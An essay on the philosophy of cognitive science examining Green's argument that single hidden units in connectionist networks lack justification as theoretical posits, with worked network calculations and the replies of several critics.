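# The justification problem for individual hidden units in neural networks

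## Hidden units and the role of posits in a theory

A neural network is a set of simple computing units that turn an input into an output by passing numbers to one another along weighted connections. When a researcher uses such a network to explain something people can do, such as recognising a written word, what reason is there to include any particular unit?

The question is hardest for hidden units, which lie between a network's inputs and outputs. Training shapes their activity without anyone assigning them a meaning. Psychologists and philosophers came to the problem through connectionism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes as an approach to human cognition that uses these networks as mathematical models. Connectionism developed as a rival to models of the mind built from explicit rules and symbols. Green (1998), in *Are Connectionist Models Theories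 of Cognition?*, argued that many parts of a connectionist model are optional in a way that the parts of a traditional theory are not. That argument depends on how networks compute and on what scientists ordinarily expect of the unobservable things they posit.

### How a network computes

Every unit has an activation and every connection has a weight, both of which are numbers. The influence of one unit on the next is the sending unit's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit up and a negative weight pushes it down. The receiving unit adds up these influences and converts the sum into its own activation by a fixed formula, its activation function. One common choice is the step function, which gives 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Another is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly with the sum.

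Modellers usually arrange the units in layers. They set the activations of the input layer to encode a problem, let the numbers propagate forward, and read the answer off the output layer. Any units in between are hidden. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, defines hidden units as those that take part in representing neither the input nor the output.

Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, works through a network of five units. A and B are inputs, C and D are hidden, and E is the output. The weights from A are 0.5 to C and 0.4 to D; the weights from B are 0.3 to C and 0.2 to D. C connects to E with a weight of 1.5, and D connects to E with a weight of 0.8. The hidden units simply take on the sum they receive, while E has a step function with a threshold of 1.0. Set A to 1 and B to 0, and the calculation runs:

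- C = (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.3) = 0.5
- D = (1 × 0.4) + (0 × 0.2) = 0.4
- input to E = (0.5 × 1.5) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.75 + 0.32 = 1.07

Since 1.07 is above 1.0, E turns on. Green stops at this one case, but the same weights settle the other three:

| A | B | C | D | Input to E | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.07 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.68 | 1 |
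| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Green remarks that the example calculates nothing of importance, and the full table confirms this, since E just copies A. But the network has all the working parts of a larger one, and it is small enough that a reader can work out by hand what deleting C or D would do.

The standard argument for hidden units uses exclusive or, a logical function whose output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network with no hidden layer cannot compute it. With both inputs off, the output unit receives 0 and must stay off, so its threshold cannot be below 0. Either input alone must turn the output on, so each of the two weights must be greater than the threshold. Both weights are therefore positive, and their sum is also greater than the threshold, so the output comes on when both inputs are on, when it should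 be off.

Two hidden units with step functions are enough to compute exclusive-or. Every connection from the two inputs has a weight of 1. One hidden unit has a threshold of 0.5, so it turns on when at least one input is on. The other has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both are. The first unit connects to the output with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of −1. The output has a threshold of 0.5, so it turns on only when exactly one input is on. It is easy to say what each hidden unit in this network is for, because someone chose its weights for that purpose.

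### Where the weights come from

Almost nobody builds a working network that way. In Green's example the weights are simply given, as he points out in a note, but normally they come from training. The modeller starts with random weights, presents an input for which the right output is known, and compares the network's output with it. For a network with no hidden layer the correction can follow the delta rule:

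change in weight = learning rate × (desired activation − actual activation) × activation of the sending unit

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the output unit was at 0 but should have been at 1, and the sending unit was at 1. The weight between them goes up by 0.1. If the sending unit was at 0, it didn't contribute to the error, so its weight doesn't change. The modeller repeats this over all the examples, usually many times.

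The delta rule needs a desired activation for the receiving unit, but hidden units have none because the training examples specify only inputs and outputs. As Smolensky observes, nobody prescribes the values of hidden units even during training. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a solution, the generalised delta rule, better known as backpropagation. It calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error at the output and adjusts the weights leading into that unit accordingly. Each hidden unit comes to respond to particular inputs as a by-product of thousands of such adjustments.

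The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that networks with the same connections but different random starting weights often learn a task equally well. Their hidden layers tend to group the inputs in similar ways, even when the individual weights and activations are very different. So the seventh hidden unit in one trained network need not correspond to the seventh in another.

### Distributed and localist coding

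A trained hidden unit may not stand for any one thing. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways a network can represent entities. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

They illustrate the difference with a network that maps a word's spelling to its meaning. The bottom layer has units for particular letters in particular positions, and the top layer has units for elements of meaning. In the local version, each word has its own unit in the middle layer. The letters of "cat" turn on the "cat" unit, which turns on the elements of meaning that belong to cats. It is obvious that this works and what the middle unit does.

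In the distributed version, each middle unit responds to a set of words, for instance all the four-letter words with a certain beginning. When active, it sends input to every element of meaning that occurs in any word of its set, so one unit alone selects far too many elements. But "cat" belongs to several sets and turns on several units, and an element of meaning becomes active only if it receives input from all of them. The active elements are then those of "cat", plus an occasional extra one that happens to receive input from all the same units.

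Hinton and colleagues work out how often that accident happens. Let *p* be the proportion of words whose meaning contains a given element, *w* the number of words in each set, and *u* the number of middle units that a word turns on. Consider an element that is not part of the word's meaning. The chance that none of the other *w* − 1 words in a set has it either is (1 − *p*)^(*w*−1). The element gets through wrongly only if every one of the *u* sets contains some word that has it, and the probability of that is

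*f* = [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*w*−1)]^*u*

If *p* = 0.01 and each set contains ten words, the chance of a wrong element is about 9 per cent with one active unit and about 5 in a million with five. The five middle units together single out "cat" almost perfectly, although none of them does so alone. The formula assumes that the sets are independent and every connection is in place, so a real network would not match it exactly, but it explains how units with vague individual responses can together form a precise code.

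In the cleanest case, every unit in a localist model has one unambiguous interpretation, such as a letter or a word. Some defenders of localist modelling require less. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, characterises localist models by the presence of localist representations and allows them to contain distributed ones as well. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, restates the exact condition, which applies to one kind of item at a time. For example, a model is localist for words if, for every word it has learned, at least one unit responds maximally to that word. Several units may respond maximally to the same word.

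A localist unit can also respond to things it does not represent. Page gives the example of a cell that represents his great-aunt. It would respond quite strongly to a picture of his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to a picture of a famously large wrestler. An observer who saw only these partial responses might conclude that the cell belonged to a distributed code. So responding to many things does not by itself show that a unit lacks an interpretation, and this applies to hidden units too.

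Whether a code is local or distributed also depends on what we take it to represent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network that classifies animals, with input units for features such as hooves or fangs. Each feature has its own unit, so features are coded locally, but each animal is coded as a pattern over many units. Hidden units are often distributed at both levels, so no one unit is the only one that responds to a particular feature or animal. The choice of coding therefore matters to anyone who wants to derive a theory from a network. *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), a reply to Page's first article, holds that the main advantage of localist networks is that their processing is transparent, and that distributed representations cannot normally be interpreted theoretically.

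### What a posit does in a theory

A shorter version of Green's *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* starts from the usual distinction between a scientific theory's empirical terms, which refer to things people can observe, and its theoretical terms, which refer to things people cannot observe but which improve the theory's predictions. The things that theoretical terms refer to are the theory's posits, the entities or rules it assumes in order to explain what people observe. Realist philosophers hold that posits are actual objects that cannot be observed, while instrumentalists regard them as convenient fictions, worth keeping only because they make predictions more accurate. Green thinks that most research psychologists are realists who have never given the alternative much thought.

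Green's example from outside psychology is the gene. Gregor Mendel could not observe anything that corresponded to a gene, but by assuming genes he could predict what proportion of each later generation would show a trait. Each gene he assumed accounted for a trait. Green includes recessive genes in this claim, though they may have no visible effect in the plant that carries them. Suppose two purple-flowered pea plants each have one gene for purple flowers and one recessive gene for white. Each passes on one of its two genes at random, so about a quarter of the offspring receive two genes for white and have white flowers. Without the white gene, which had no visible effect in either parent, the theory could not explain how purple parents have white offspring.

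A realist and an instrumentalist can agree that Mendel's genes had a specific role in the theory well before anyone established what they were made of. Whether genes were real remained controversial until biologists discovered their molecular basis in DNA, and that discovery changed the concept a good deal.

Green's psychological example is Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's model of memory, taken from their 1971 article in *Scientific American*. Information passes from the senses into a short-term store, which holds a limited number of items for as long as a person keeps rehearsing them. If there are too many, some are lost. With enough rehearsal, items move into a long-term store, which has practically unlimited capacity and keeps them without further rehearsal. Nobody can observe either store directly, but each has its own properties, and the model specifies which one is at work in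 a given memory task. The short-term store is needed to explain why people lose items from a list that is too long to rehearse, and the long-term store to explain how they remember anything they have stopped rehearsing.

Green suggests that this precision is partly why scientists were willing to accept the stores. It also gave them something to test. Many experiments in the 1960s and 1970s tried to block one store in order to observe the other alone, and researchers worked hard to keep long-term memory from affecting the results of short-term tasks. Later psychologists divided the stores further. Alan Baddeley broke the short-term store into subsystems for different senses under a central executive, and Endel Tulving split the long-term store into four systems, including one for personal events and one for skills. Researchers ran thousands of experiments to show that each of these systems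 could operate independently, usually by trying to block the others.

Researchers can block part of a network directly because they can change any activation or weight. Ablation means replacing a unit's activity with a fixed or uninformative value, such as zero, to see what changes. Researchers can also lesion a network, which means damaging a group of units or connections to study the resulting deficits. For example, Hinton and colleagues added noise to every connection of the middle units in a network that had learned the meanings of twenty words.

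## The argument that a single hidden unit lacks justification

Green makes his case by asking what justifies two theoretical entities, a rule in a grammar and a hidden unit in a network. The rule is ATTACH-NOUN, from Robert Berwick's computer model of how people acquire syntax. Green answers that without this rule, the model would not attach nouns to noun phrases and its output would be ungrammatical. For an arbitrary hidden unit, "unit 123", he thinks the right answer is probably "No reason in particular", because the network would probably do just as well without it.

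Green requires that deleting a part cause the predictable loss of the job the theory gave it, not just a drop in performance. Suppose deleting unit 123 from a network that reads words aloud lowers its accuracy from 94 to 91 per cent, and the new errors fall on words with nothing in common. The unit made a difference, but nobody could say what it was for. For the unit to match ATTACH-NOUN, the modeller would have to say in advance which words would go wrong and why.

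### The argument in steps

Green does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every unit, connection and rule in a connectionist model is a theoretical entity, as a gene or a memory store is in its own theory.
2. A theory has a reason to include a theoretical entity if the entity does a specific job, so that removing it would cause the predictable loss of that job.
3. In a network with distributed representations, no single hidden unit corresponds to a particular aspect of the network's performance.
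4. The network would therefore probably perform just as well without any given hidden unit.
5. So there is no particular reason to include that unit.
6. So the network's success does not confirm its specific features, and it teaches us little about the mind unless someone can say what the units stand for.

The fourth step is a guess, since Green says "probably" and reports no experiment. It also does not follow from the third step alone, because a distributed code can make every unit essential. In Hinton and colleagues' word network, for instance, if "cat" turns on five middle units and its elements of meaning need input from all five, silencing any one of them wipes out the whole meaning of "cat". Units are dispensable only if the network has some redundancy, which Green assumes when he calls connectionist networks flexible.

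### Learned rules and learned units

Berwick's program learned rules such as ATTACH-NOUN, just as training produced unit 123, so the rule's justification can't be that a linguist wrote it for a purpose. *Computational Analogues of Constraints on Grammars* (Berwick, 1980) describes an early version of the program, which starts with no grammar rules and tries to work out the structure of simple English sentences. Each rule it acquires has the form "if this pattern, then this action". The pattern describes the state of the analysis at one moment, including the next few words or phrases waiting for a place in the sentence. The action is one of four, such as attaching the next item to the phrase under construction or swapping the next two items.

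The program learns nothing as long as a known rule applies. If it gets stuck, it uses the state where it got stuck as the pattern of a new rule, tries the actions in turn, and saves the first one that works. It never undoes structure it has already built, so it treats the exact stopping point as the location of the fault. Each rule therefore came from a particular place in a particular sentence where the program could not continue without it.

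Sampson (1986), in a review of Berwick's book *The Acquisition of Syntactic Knowledge*, complains that Berwick is vague about how well the later program did. The target was a set of about 100 rules that Mitchell Marcus had written by hand for an earlier parser. Berwick says in one place that his program acquired about 70 per cent of them, and in another that it learned some 70 to 100 rules. But even if the program missed a third of English grammar, we could still say what ATTACH-NOUN does.

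Backpropagation also uses errors to adjust the network, but it spreads each correction over many weights. The modeller normally chooses the number of hidden units before training, so unit 123 was not added to fix a particular error.

### 326 units and 72 units

Green then contrasts such networks with Atkinson and Shiffrin's memory model, whose success was evidence that there are at least two kinds of memory store. Green finds it ridiculous to think that if a network with 326 units correctly predicts how people perform some task, this is evidence that exactly 326 units govern the task. The modeller might have got equally good results with 325 or 327 units, or even 300 or 350, and nobody knows what the units are units of. Coltheart, in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, lists the sufficiency of a theory among the things psychologists have hoped to establish by simulation. The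 working network does establish something of that kind by showing that 326 units are enough, but it doesn't show that the task requires them.

A modeller might reply that the number of units was never part of the claim, and that the network tests only a general architecture with certain rules for activation and learning. Green considers this claim too weak to have much scientific value. He appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to propose bold conjectures and expose them to refutation. Green doesn't adopt all of Popper's philosophy, but he holds that a theory loses significance when its supporters protect its details from being wrong. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, rejects Green's starting point because he denies that units are the theoretical terms.

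To show how little we might learn from a working network, Green imagines a historian who wants to understand revolutions. The historian encodes the state of the economy before each uprising, the morale of the population, the political ideas in fashion and so on as inputs. The outputs are possible outcomes, such as a revolution, or an uprising that the government puts down by force. Between them he places a layer of exactly 72 hidden units, whose activity he describes as a distributed representation of social and political conditions in the period. The simulation works very well, and even reproduces events in the right order over several years on either side of each uprising.

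The historian has not learned from the network's 72 hidden units that revolutions involve 72 of anything, even approximately. Green allows that the historian might have a case if the units corresponded to, say, political leaders or parties. As things stand, he can only repeat that the representation is distributed and point out that the network works.

### The degrees-of-freedom charge

Connectionist models often succeed where symbolic models fail. Green also suggests that this may be due as much to their huge number of extra degrees of freedom as to any real advantage in explaining cognition. Degrees of freedom are the quantities that a modeller or a training procedure can adjust to make a model fit the data. A straight line has two, its slope and its height, so fitting a line to two points gives no evidence about what produced them.

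If the historian's network has ten input units, 72 hidden units and four output units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, it has 72 × (10 + 4) = 1,008 adjustable weights. There have been far fewer than 1,008 independent revolutions to fit them to.

The crudest version of the charge can be tested, because a network that had merely used its many weights to fit the training examples should do badly on new ones. Green's 2001 article reports such a test of LOGINET2, a network he had built. He trained it on 80 per cent of the standard transformations of propositional logic, such as turning a conditional statement into an equivalent one with "or". It then got the remaining 20 per cent right with no further training. So a network with many weights has not necessarily just memorised its examples. But logic is a very regular domain, and the historian could not count on the same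 result. The test also did not explain what the hidden units do, and Green says that nobody can characterise their activity in logical terms.

The charge is about the network as a whole. Each hidden unit in the historian's network accounts for 14 of the 1,008 weights, so deleting one would hardly reduce the network's flexibility. Spare weights make it more plausible that *some* hidden unit could be removed without loss, but they don't show that unit 123 could.

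### Three questions about doing without a unit

The claim that a network would perform as well without a unit could be an answer to any of three questions:

- Does the trained network still work after someone removes the unit?
- Does a network that has one unit fewer from the start learn the task as well?
- Does another network that succeeds at the task contain any counterpart of the unit?

Green does not separate claims about removing a unit from claims about building a different network. His remark about unit 123 reads most naturally as a claim about removal, while the comparison of 326 units with 325 is about building a different network. His argument that so much of a network is optional that its success confirms few of its specific features requires that other successful networks lack those features.

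The answers can differ, even for the tiny network in which Green connects inputs A and B to output E through hidden units C and D. E needs an input above 1.0 to turn on, and in the intact network it simply copies A. Setting one hidden unit to zero gives the following:

| A | B | Input to E, intact | Input to E without D | Input to E without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.07 (on) | 0.75 (off) | 0.32 (off) |
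| 0 | 1 | 0.61 (off) | 0.45 (off) | 0.16 (off) |
| 1 | 1 | 1.68 (on) | 1.20 (on) | 0.48 (off) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 (off) | 0 (off) | 0 (off) |

Without C, E never comes on. Without D, E comes on only when both inputs are on, so the network computes "A and B" instead of copying A. This network therefore needs both hidden units, but a network with a single hidden unit can do the same task if that unit copies A, ignores B and sends its activation to E with a weight of 1.5. E then receives 1.5 when A is on and 0 when A is off. This hidden unit isn't a counterpart of C or D, since both of them respond to B.

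The answers are different for the exclusive-or network. If the "both" unit, the hidden unit that comes on only when both inputs are on, is removed, the output wrongly comes on in that case. This is the same kind of answer that Green gives for ATTACH-NOUN. A single hidden unit could not be the only route from the inputs to the output, because it would have to distinguish the exclusive-or cases by itself, which Minsky and Papert's result rules out. But another network of the same size can compute exclusive-or without a "both" unit, using one hidden unit for "A but not B" and one for "B but not A". So the task requires two hidden units, and the original network requires the two it has, but the task does not require those two in particular.

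Removing a unit from a trained network could also be harmless even if a smaller network, trained without that unit, would do worse. Green concedes in a note that performance must suffer at some point if one keeps removing units, but says that modellers usually work well above that point to speed up learning and improve generalisation. A unit might therefore have been useful during training even if the finished network doesn't need it.

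An experimenter who deletes unit 123 and sees no change has learned only the effect of removing it. I expect the existence of counterparts to matter more for a theory of the mind, and Green offers no evidence about whether they exist.

If every network that learned a task developed much the same unit, that would suggest the unit arises because of the task itself, even if each network could still perform the task without it. A unit found in only one network would look like an accident of that network's training run, even if removing it badly harmed performance.

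### Whether the trouble is dispensability or missing interpretation

C and D are both indispensable, and we can say exactly what goes wrong without either, but neither stands for anything in a person's mind. In the 2001 article, Green insists on asking what each part of a model stands for in the domain it models. In a diagram of an atom, for example, some circles stand for protons and others for electrons. He finds no such counterparts for the units of a connectionist model. So we can know that a unit is indispensable and still learn nothing about cognition from it.

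Conversely, a unit can have an interpretation even though the network could do without it. Page allows a localist model to have several units that respond maximally to the same word. If two units both stand for "cat" and either is enough, the network can lose one without any change in its output. The lost unit would still have had a clear function, which was to stand for "cat". Its dispensability leaves us without a reason to posit two "cat" units rather than one, but gives us no reason to doubt that the model should have a "cat" unit.

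Grainger and Jacobs (1998), in *Localist Connectionism Fits the Bill*, reply that Green's problem arises only for models with distributed hidden units. The units of a localist model stand for things such as letters and words, which readers have learned from repeated exposure. Grainger and Jacobs justify the units only by what they stand for, and don't claim that removing any single unit would make the model fail.

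Green thinks connectionist models could count as theories of cognition if their units stood for neurons and modellers kept to principles known to hold for neurons. Green says we would then not expect a single unit to represent a concept, just as we don't expect a single neuron to. He no longer asks for each unit to have a specific cognitive job, and his proposal doesn't require that losing a particular neuron remove a particular ability. He objects to existing models because their units differ from real neurons. For instance, a typical unit excites some of its neighbours and inhibits others, but few neurons in the mammalian brain do both.

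Early atomic theory also relied on vast numbers of entities whose character was mostly unknown, so a connectionist might ask for the same patience with hidden units. Green gives a similar answer here, that we know pretty well what atoms are and where we would find them. He does not say that physics has a separate reason for each atom.

The argument depends mainly on the missing interpretation, at least when the unit is supposed to tell us about the mind. When Green retells the story of the historian in 2001, he leaves out the number 72 and complains only that the hidden units correspond to nothing in history or political science. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Do Connectionist Networks Model Cognition?* (2004), he again complains that it was never completely clear what the components of networks map on to.

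This is a problem for the second step of the 1998 argument, which requires each entity to have a specific job. ATTACH-NOUN has such a job and also stands for a rule that speakers supposedly follow. A unit that stood for a neuron would stand for something without having a job of its own that anyone could name. If Green would accept that unit, his demand for a specific job is stricter than his own standard for a theory.

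### A claim about the mind or an explanation of the network

A psychologist who includes a hidden unit in a model of reading needs a reason to believe that something in readers corresponds to it. Someone explaining how a trained network itself turns inputs into outputs does not need such a reason, because the unit is part of the network, and anyone with access to it can read off the unit's weights and activation. But they must still justify mentioning that unit in the explanation.

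Green would not accept an explanation of the network as a theory of cognition. He discusses Michael McCloskey's argument in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that networks are not theories but may help scientists develop them. On Green's account, McCloskey compares networks with laboratory animals, which researchers study to generalise to humans. Green replies that rats share much of our physiology and evolutionary history, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to assume that networks resemble us. He adds that a network is a formal system, so running it amounts to carrying out a mathematical derivation. These are reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions about minds from networks, but they are not objections to explaining the network itself, and knowing its exact structure helps to explain it.

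The steps of Green's argument fare differently under the two aims:

| Step | Hidden unit as a claim about the mind | Hidden unit in an explanation of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit is a theoretical entity | Green needs this, and Goldsmith denies it | Fails, because the unit is open to inspection |
| A justified entity has a specific job, which is lost without it | A strict condition, which neurons would not meet | Survives only as a possible standard for mentioning a unit |
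| No hidden unit corresponds to a particular aspect of performance | Follows from how the modeller describes a distributed network | Becomes a factual claim, perhaps true of some units and false of others |
| The network would do as well without the unit | Leaves open what the unit stands for | Becomes testable by removing the unit |
| Success does not confirm the number of units | Survives | No longer matters, because anyone can count them |

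The objection about degrees of freedom also changes when the goal is to explain the network itself. Extra weights make a network's success weaker evidence for a claim about people, but here they are just part of what has to be explained.

A hidden unit can belong in an explanation of a network's output even if the output would be the same without it. Suppose we lower E's threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 in Green's five-unit network, and turn A on and B off. C now sends E 0.75 and D sends it 0.32. Either amount is enough to turn E on, so E would still come on if we removed just C or just D. If we left out each unit for that reason, we would leave out both, and the explanation would contain nothing that turns E on.

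## Whether individual units are the posits of a connectionist theory

Green's argument begins with the claim that every unit in a connectionist model is a theoretical entity. If that claim is wrong, a psychologist may not need a reason for unit 123, just as an astronomer needs no separate reason to believe in each line of a program that predicts eclipses. Several critics made this objection in *Psycoloquy*, an electronic journal that published Green's article in April 1998 and then more than a dozen commentaries and replies. They disagreed about what a connectionist theory posits instead of individual units.

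### Molecules and units

One of the journal's referees suggested that the theoretical entity is the general type of unit, not any particular unit. The referee compared networks to the physics that explains how a gas behaves by the motion of a vast, unspecified number of molecules. For example, molecules create pressure on the walls of a container by hitting them. Removing one particular molecule, say molecule 123, would have no measurable effect, but physicists still believe that molecules exist.

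Green answers in a note that scientists have plenty of independent evidence for molecules and know a lot about their properties, whereas modellers posit units only to make their networks behave as they want and have no other evidence that the units exist.

But individual molecules have no specific jobs either. If independent evidence is enough to justify them, Green would accept them, as he would neurons, even though they don't meet his demand for a specific job. He can still object that nobody has found connectionist units outside connectionist networks.

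The referee's comparison has a weakness that Green doesn't mention. The molecules of a pure gas are interchangeable, but training makes hidden units different from one another. In Green's five-unit network, hidden unit C's connection to the output is almost twice as strong as hidden unit D's, and removing C does more damage. So we learn little about the trained network from a claim about the general type of unit, even though the trained network's success is the evidence for that claim.

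Green thinks it is too weak to claim only that some network of roughly this kind is at work, but a theory can claim more than that without positing exactly 326 units. Clark, in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, discusses competence models, which describe the abstract structure of a solution to a problem without specifying one algorithm. Such a model can be quite detailed, and it is meant to pick out a class of algorithms by what they have in common. A connectionist could likewise look for a property that the successful networks share and posit that property.

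### Claims about whole networks

Goldsmith argues that scientists, rather than models, put forward theories. In his view, the network is a tool, and the theory is in the article where the researcher uses the network to help state and defend some ideas. The terms of that theory refer to functional properties of networks, such as stable attractors.

A stable attractor is a pattern of activity that a network tends to settle into from any similar pattern. Suppose a reading network has an attractor for the meaning of "cat", and the printed word produces a slightly distorted version of it. The units then influence one another until the distortion disappears. Many units take part in this, and no single unit is the attractor.

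Goldsmith's main example is a set of simulations by David Plaut and Tim Shallice. They varied the number of units and other details of a reading network, and found that its typical errors after damage depended much more on attractors than on those details. An attractor can also meet the standard that Green set with the grammar rule ATTACH-NOUN, because we can say that without it the network would no longer correct slightly distorted patterns.

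Goldsmith takes a more general defence from the psychologist Mark Seidenberg, who in 1993 distinguished two kinds of theory. Researchers build a descriptive theory around their experimental data, to describe the phenomena systematically and predict new ones. An explanatory theory relies on a small set of concepts that have support from outside the task. Seidenberg wanted to derive explanatory theories from general connectionist principles and the conditions of a particular domain, such as reading. Goldsmith thinks Green is asking for a descriptive theory.

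Seidenberg's own example was a model of reading aloud that he and James McClelland had published in 1989. On the traditional account, readers use one process for irregular words such as "pint", whose pronunciation they have to look up, and another for made-up words such as "vint", which they can only pronounce by rule. Seidenberg and McClelland claimed that a single process handles both, with no stored entry for any word. They also connected the effect of how common a word is with the effect of how consistently people pronounce its spelling pattern. ("Pint" has an inconsistent pattern because "mint" and "hint" don't rhyme with it.) Some of these claims preceded the modelling and others came out of it. Experiments could provide evidence against any of them, and none is about a particular hidden unit.

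Goldsmith doesn't try to justify unit 123, on the grounds that the theory never mentioned it. I think this is a good answer to Green's question, but it makes the network's success harder to use as evidence. If a network reads aloud without stored words, we learn only that such reading is possible. To support the claim that attractors matter, a modeller also needs examples of networks that lack attractors and fail. Thomas (2004), in *The State of Connectionist Modelling in 2004*, similarly says that a model testing a specific hypothesis should fail to reproduce the data if the modeller removes the constraints that the hypothesis imposes.

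Another question is which parts of the program belong to the theory. Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, discusses Latimer's suggestion that psychologists remove surplus meanings from a hypothetical construct when they implement it as variables and algorithms. But implementation also adds details that the theory doesn't specify. A psychologist with a verbal theory of reading may have no view about the number of hidden units, but has to choose a number before the program will run.

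Green and Thomas draw opposite conclusions from the fact that the choice of how many hidden units to use often makes little difference. Green concludes that we learn little from a successful network. Thomas thinks that a model which works with 22 hidden units and fails with 21 is very probably useless, because nobody has an empirical reason to prefer 22. Both can be right, because if networks of many sizes reproduce the data, their success does not support any one size but does give some support to whatever the networks have in common. Thomas mentions researchers who use the number of hidden units to explain cognitive development, intelligence or developmental disorders. The number is part of their theories, which Thomas calls half finished at best.

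By 2001 Green was also considering the view that models connect an abstract theory to particular cases. He objected that connectionists have no well-articulated abstract theory for their networks to connect to cases. Goldsmith could point to attractors, to learning by small reductions in error, and to the storage of many items in the same weights. Whether these amount to a theory or just a vocabulary for describing networks is still in dispute. I think Seidenberg's claims about reading are specific enough to be a theory, though a mere list of terms would not be.

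Michael McCloskey goes further than Goldsmith. In *Networks and Theories*, he denies that networks are even simulations of theories. According to Green, McCloskey compares networks to laboratory animals, in that they are useful because a researcher can do things to them that would be impossible or unethical with a person.

Green's objection that we have no reason to expect networks to resemble us the way rats do seems right to me as far as it goes. Some resemblance in behaviour is not enough to give us a reason because, as Green says, if sharing a few properties made one thing a model of another, everything would model everything else.

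Green's other objection, that running a network is only a mathematical derivation, is weaker, because people can learn a great deal from a calculation they couldn't do in their heads. Green himself had to run his logic network, LOGINET2, to find out how it would handle new examples. The same objection would also apply to Berwick's grammar program, which Green treats as a model based on a proper theory.

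### Units with labels

Other critics keep individual units as posits but require each to have a meaning. Grainger and Jacobs point out that all the units in a localist model are the same kind of device, and that a unit's position in the network determines what it represents. In McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of word recognition, for instance, a unit represents a particular word because the units for that word's letters, each in the right place, excite it. The modeller's name for the unit just makes the model easier to follow.

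A label gives us a reason to include one unit for "cart", but not a second. To justify the second, we would need some fact about readers that we can't explain with only one.

Damage might provide a reason to posit two units for each word instead of one. If an injury destroyed each word unit with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others, a model with one unit for each word would lose about 10 per cent of its words. A model with two would lose about 1 per cent, because a word is lost only when both its units are destroyed. A patient's loss of 1 per cent of words wouldn't show which model was right, because a milder injury to single units would have the same effect. But if the probability doubled to 20 per cent, the losses would double to 20 per cent with single units and quadruple to 4 per cent with pairs. A psychologist who could measure such a quadrupling would have a reason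 to posit pairs, though still no reason to prefer one member of a pair to the other.

Grainger and Jacobs recommend comparing models that differ in only one feature, such as interactivity. In word recognition, interactivity means that active word units can influence the letter units below them. If only the model with interactivity matches readers' performance, the modeller has a reason to include the whole set of connections from words to letters. The same method could compare a model that has one "cart" unit with a model that has two. Grainger and Jacobs accept that models tend to become less transparent as they become more complex, so labelling every unit doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the whole model.

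In 2001 Green complicated the appeal to labels by distinguishing what a term in a theory stands for from what that thing itself means. A term in physics can stand for an electron, which does not mean anything. A term in psychology can stand for someone's belief that it is raining, and that belief is about the rain. Green calls the relation between the term and the belief "t-representation" (for "theoretical") and the relation between the belief and the rain "s-representation" (for "semantic").

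Green accuses Smolensky of saying what units mean before saying what they correspond to in a person's head. Smolensky says that the numerical variables in a network correspond semantically to fine-grained features, below the level of the concepts people consciously use to describe a task. A critic could accept every such interpretation and still ask what in a person's head has that meaning, because the interpretation applies to a person only if something in the person corresponds to the unit.

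Grainger and Jacobs answer the theoretical question by saying that their units stand for letters and words that the brain has learned. Calling a unit "cart" doesn't settle the empirical question of whether a reader's brain contains anything like a separate item for each word. But Green at least knows what to look for, which he doesn't with a hidden unit in a distributed network.

### Genes before DNA

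A connectionist might reply that scientists often use an entity long before they can identify it. Michael Thomas and Tony Stone made this argument in 1998 with Green's own example, the gene. In Thomas's later summary, hidden units are useful to a theory although nobody can yet define how biology realises them, as was once true of genes.

Green's description of Mendelian genetics contains a reply to Thomas and Stone's analogy between hidden units and genes. Genes were worth positing before anyone knew what they were made of because they had the specific role of being responsible for a trait. The analogy addresses our ignorance of what hidden units are made of, but it doesn't give them a specific role like that.

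The later history of genetics is less favourable to Green than Mendel's work on peas. Geneticists found that many genes with small effects influence a trait such as height, and that one gene can affect several traits. This looks more like a distributed code. They still kept genes in their theory, partly because they could by then trace them to locations on chromosomes. So a theory can keep an entity that doesn't correspond to a single trait, as long as there is other evidence for that entity. The analogy gives connectionists a reason to look for such evidence about hidden units, but doesn't provide it.

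By 2004 Thomas thought the link between hidden units and brain circuits was too vague to mean much, and advised connectionists to define the units by their computational role. He described a hidden unit as "an informational carving knife", which helps divide the space of possible representations in some domain.

In the simple case of the exclusive-or network, the four possible inputs form the corners of a square, with A along the bottom and B up the side. The hidden unit that comes on when at least one input is on divides the square along the line A + B = 0.5. The unit that comes on only when both are on divides it along A + B = 1.5. The strip between the two lines contains exactly the two corners where the output should be on.

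The alternative network, with one unit for "A but not B" and one for "B but not A", divides the input space along different lines, A − B = 0.5 and B − A = 0.5. Its output comes on outside the strip between them. Each hidden unit in either network has a clear role, but we can't tell from the task which pair of lines a person uses.

Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, suggests how researchers could use networks to study people. He thinks of hidden units as detectors of the input properties a network needs to solve its problem. If every network that learned a task proved sensitive to the same properties, researchers would have grounds to suspect that people are too, and could test whether they are. He warns that two systems can give the same answers by different methods, as a pocket calculator and a schoolchild do when they multiply.

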